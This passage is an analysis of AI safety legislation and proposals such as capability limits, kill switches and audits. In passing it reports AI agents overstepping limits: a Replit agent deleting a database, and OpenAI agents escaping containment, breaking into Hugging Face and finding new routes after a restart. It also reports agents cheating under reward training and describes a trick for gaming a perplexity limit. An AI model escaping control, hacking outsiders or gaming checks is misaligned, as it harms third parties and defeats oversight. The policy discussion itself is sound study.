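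*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, identifies another weakness in the law, which binds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to check that they keep them. California has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Companies' incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public gets only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

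By contrast, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines loss of control very broadly. A system need meet only one of seven criteria, which include behaving "contrary to its instruction or programming" and operating beyond its intended scope. The Replit agent's deletion of a database would count, and so would a chatbot's use of a word its operator had forbidden. Government testers would therefore collect many cases and then have to work out which ones mattered.

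The bill would make developers of advanced systems take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that did not take part could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill does not require a system to pass the tests, so a company could release its model even after an alarming report from the government, unless another law stopped it.

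The same bill defines superintelligence in much bleaker terms. A system must match or exceed people at most tasks and also have the potential to change itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control". Under this definition, an AI far cleverer than any person would not be a superintelligence if people could be sure of controlling it. The senators have made the danger part of the definition, which avoids the question of whether intelligence itself causes that danger. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the bill would have the department propose ways to prevent or manage it, including "potential nationalization".

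### Bans with an exit

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

The first condition fits the current-methods claim. Anyone who accepted the general claim would think that scientists could never truthfully reach such a consensus, and would have reason to ask for a permanent ban instead. The second condition would matter even if engineers could build a perfectly obedient superintelligence, because the public might not want one, or might not want the company that owned it to have so much power.

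OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In 2023, its *Governance of superintelligence* argued that stopping superintelligence would be very difficult. This version of the arrival claim was one of the company's two reasons for building the technology. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They said every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

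Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up. Altman and Brockman come close to saying that loss of control is a property of intelligence when they write that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". But they would loosen the limits as safety techniques improved, which makes sense only if better techniques can help. They would also loosen them as people became more capable, so part of their worry is the gap between people and machines, whatever the machines are like.

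A limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It is called perplexity, and it measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

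perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so the industry could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until it had better safeguards.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could game it by adding a final step that moves half of the model's probability from every real word to a meaningless symbol, and having its product ignore the symbol. This would halve each *p* and double the perplexity, from 4 to 8 in the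 example, but customers would notice no difference. An inspector with access to the model could catch this trick, but perhaps not subtler ones.

More worryingly, Kaplan also expects a limit on perplexity to push laboratories towards more training by reward, which can make a model a better agent without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI traced some of its agents' cheating to this kind of training. The limit could therefore encourage companies to build systems that are harder to control.

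This is a good argument against relying on perplexity alone, but not against limits in general. Boxers dehydrate themselves before the weigh-in to qualify for a lower weight class, but the classes still keep heavyweights away from flyweights. Companies could combine several measures, and governments could limit the computing power used in training. By early December neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced an agreed limit.

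### Who has to prove what

The talks that seemed most likely to produce an American law in 2026 were about a more modest bill, which Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating with Republicans, including the majority leader, John Thune. According to KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026), the proposal would require developers of the most powerful models to assess and report serious risks and take steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, a "duty of care". Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

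Anthropic was circulating its own draft, which Politico published in October. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates complained that the draft was too weak. Anthropic said it would rewrite the section overriding some state laws because the wording was "not precise enough".

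The drafts differ over who has to prove what. This matters a great deal if the current-methods claim is true, because nobody can reliably show whether a very capable model would stay under control. A rule that made a company prove its model safe would keep such a model off the market, while one that made the government prove an imminent catastrophe would let nearly every model through. Under a duty of care, a company would have to show only that it had taken known precautions, however inadequate. The senators' draft might therefore work well against careless companies but do less about careful ones with an unsolved problem, unless the government used its power to block.

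In September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators disagreed about how far a bipartisan AI safety bill should go. By the end of the month, it was unclear whether they could introduce the bill before the November elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Rival bills fared no better. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on theirs. Senator John Kennedy had a bill for an AI kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for voting on any of them. Together, the senators had proposed nearly every remedy in the table, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far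 from erecting guardrails* (2026) points to the lack of consensus and President Trump's opposition to regulation as obstacles.

None of these bills had become law by early December. Any that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

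### Preparing for what gets through

If such systems are coming whatever Congress does, it makes sense to prepare for them. In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that society's resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI to be transformative but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects, so reforming institutions can make a large difference. Their argument doesn't depend on the claim that such systems are inevitable.

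Resilience reduces the damage an accident does. Jason Lemkin recovered his data after the Replit agent deleted his database, so it mattered much less why the agent had misbehaved. Tested backups, quick software repairs and spare hospital capacity are useful whichever claim is true, and they also protect against human hackers. That makes them unusually safe investments for a government that can't decide between the claims. They would not help against human extinction, the worst outcome under the general claim.

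Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that within weeks of the July intrusion, dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open-source tools for cyber defence. Hugging Face had turned to an open-weight Chinese model after a closed model refused to help it respond to the attack. Nvidia argued that defenders need advanced AI they can inspect and run themselves.

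Safety advocates draw nearly the opposite lesson. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, and users can sometimes strip its safeguards. If open-weight models soon match the ones that attacked Hugging Face, attackers will have them as well as defenders. Dario Amodei wanted the government to test all models above a certain level of capability before release, open or closed, and to use the results to determine whether open ones posed a greater risk. He did not ask for a ban on open models.

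Many of the companies in the alliance had also signed a letter days earlier urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. They may be right, but they gain if governments choose preparation over restriction. Preparation can also make one company pay for a risk that another created, as when Hugging Face strengthens its defences because OpenAI's agents broke in. A government that relied on preparation alone would have to make the companies creating the risks contribute to the costs, or they would have less reason to be careful.

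### The wrong fixes?

The law professor Kate Klonick thinks dramatic accounts of AI are leading legislators astray. A week after OpenAI admitted its part in the intrusion, she argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026) that a kill switch is a remedy for a machine that is too powerful, which is how OpenAI had described the problem. In her view, the problem was that the company had disabled safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed an outsider to harm. She wants Congress to require incident reports, independent audits of containment and testing, and security standards for internal tests, and to impose liability for harm to third parties.

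Klonick was criticizing the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives the day after OpenAI's announcement. By her account, the bill would cover companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue and models that cost $100 million or more in computing to train. The companies would have to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their systems, or face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

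She is right that a switch would have done little in July. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out, so it would not have known to use a switch before then. Staff had seen suspicious activity in June but decided not to stop the run. The bill's sponsors talk about rogue machines, but the bill would also require companies to report safety incidents, which is the first item on her own list.

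Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, describe SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill referred to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", and critics said that such proposals drew attention away from present problems. Yet the measures that Bareis and colleagues list are quite ordinary ways of holding a company to account. The bill would have created an oversight board, made safety tests mandatory and made companies legally liable.

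The enacted rules suggest that the criticism holds only in a narrower form. Californian and European officials asked companies for assessments, safeguards and reports despite years of warnings about uncontrollable AI. But SB 53's thresholds seem to reflect a concern with catastrophe, and they may cause the law to miss an incident like the one at Hugging Face. A legislature thinking about industrial accidents would probably have set lower thresholds, because investigators usually learn about large accidents from small ones.

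Klonick also overlooks some of what SB 53 already does. She complains that most existing and proposed rules don't cover AI that companies use internally, and that OpenAI had no duty to disclose anything before the incident. The California law requires large developers to plan for risks from internal use and send the state summaries of those risks. The summaries concern catastrophic risks, so they might not have mentioned the package store, but they are a start on the disclosure she wants.

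Her argument about timing is better. Once a government adopts a system of rules, it is hard to replace, as happened with the rules behind cookie notices. She uses this to argue against rushing into kill switches, but it applies to audits too. A government could spend years building an inspectorate for sandboxes and then find that it needed to limit AI training.

### Rules for the rich

Critics also complain that frightening language produces rules that suit the largest companies. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, describe an inverted moral panic, in which industry leaders spread alarm about their own products. They argue that licences, computing thresholds and expensive compliance procedures may keep out smaller developers and open-source competitors, though they add that this depends on how the rules are designed.

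The design so far is fairly lenient toward small companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The lead drafters of the European safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and the chapter allows simpler compliance for small ones. But Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has a threshold for computing power and none for revenue, so a small laboratory that released a large open-source model would face the same minimum fine as Google.

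Compliance is hardest on a company just above a revenue threshold. If it costs $20 million a year, it takes 4 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.02 per cent from one that earns $100 billion. Computing thresholds also cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. The Code's chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the AI Act's threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

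A limit on capability, by contrast, would let rivals catch up with the leading company, because it would have to stop at the agreed level while they kept going until they reached it. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore give up something valuable by accepting a limit, though they could still gain if raising it required safeguards that only they could afford. In *The Other AIs*, Houser (2026) suspects that a slowdown might also give some companies more time to increase revenue before going public. But she is glad that the alarm has made more legislators take regulation seriously.

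Both 2026 drafts, the senators' bill and Anthropic's, would override state laws with a single set of federal rules. That is the drafts' most obvious benefit to large companies, and it has little to do with frightening language. Overriding state laws might be reasonable if the federal rules were strong, but weak ones could leave companies with fewer duties than they have in California now.

Luccioni and LaCroix would rather apply existing laws on negligence, consumer protection and competition, and write new ones for particular uses. They object to treating AI as so exceptional that ordinary duties no longer apply. For new rules, they point to the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Governments adopted it while the science was still developing, and regular scientific assessments helped them amend it. This is a good model for regulators who don't know which claim about AI is true. But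 the protocol also restricted the production of harmful chemicals instead of only requiring manufacturers to handle them carefully, so it could equally serve as a precedent for limits on AI.

### When the next system defeats the fix

People who favour limits reply to Klonick that regulating the route one system used assumes the next system will use the same one. OpenAI's agents had found a new route within hours of the restart in July. Investigators made aviation very safe by studying one crash at a time, but unlike an aircraft, an AI agent can search for a new route after the old one is closed.

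Accidents may also grow faster than regulators learn, and learning from them works only while they remain small enough to survive. Suppose the first serious accident costs $1 million, and each new generation of AI can do ten times as much damage as the one before. A government that tightened its rules after every accident would have done so four times before the fifth, which would cost $10 billion. That is well above the line that Stix and colleagues draw for a bounded loss of control. These figures are invented, and damage may not grow so steadily.

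This reply is weaker against fixes that don't depend on predicting the next escape route. For example, regulators could require a company to stop testing after an escape until it understands why its agents tried to get out. That rule would have applied on 7 July, whichever route the agents used next. Several independent barriers also protect against routes that nobody has found yet. Audits like those Klonick proposes could check for both.

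Regulators can also ask for evidence before each increase in capability. The European Code does this in part by making companies plan safeguards for levels of risk they have not reached, and OpenAI's proposed limits would do it for the whole industry. Under this approach, a company whose systems reach a given level of capability may continue only if its safeguards are good enough.

Such a rule depends on reliable tests, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that the tests are not yet good enough. If regulators required convincing evidence and nobody could supply it, the limit would stay in place and the pause would become a ban, even though nobody had shown that the general claim was true.
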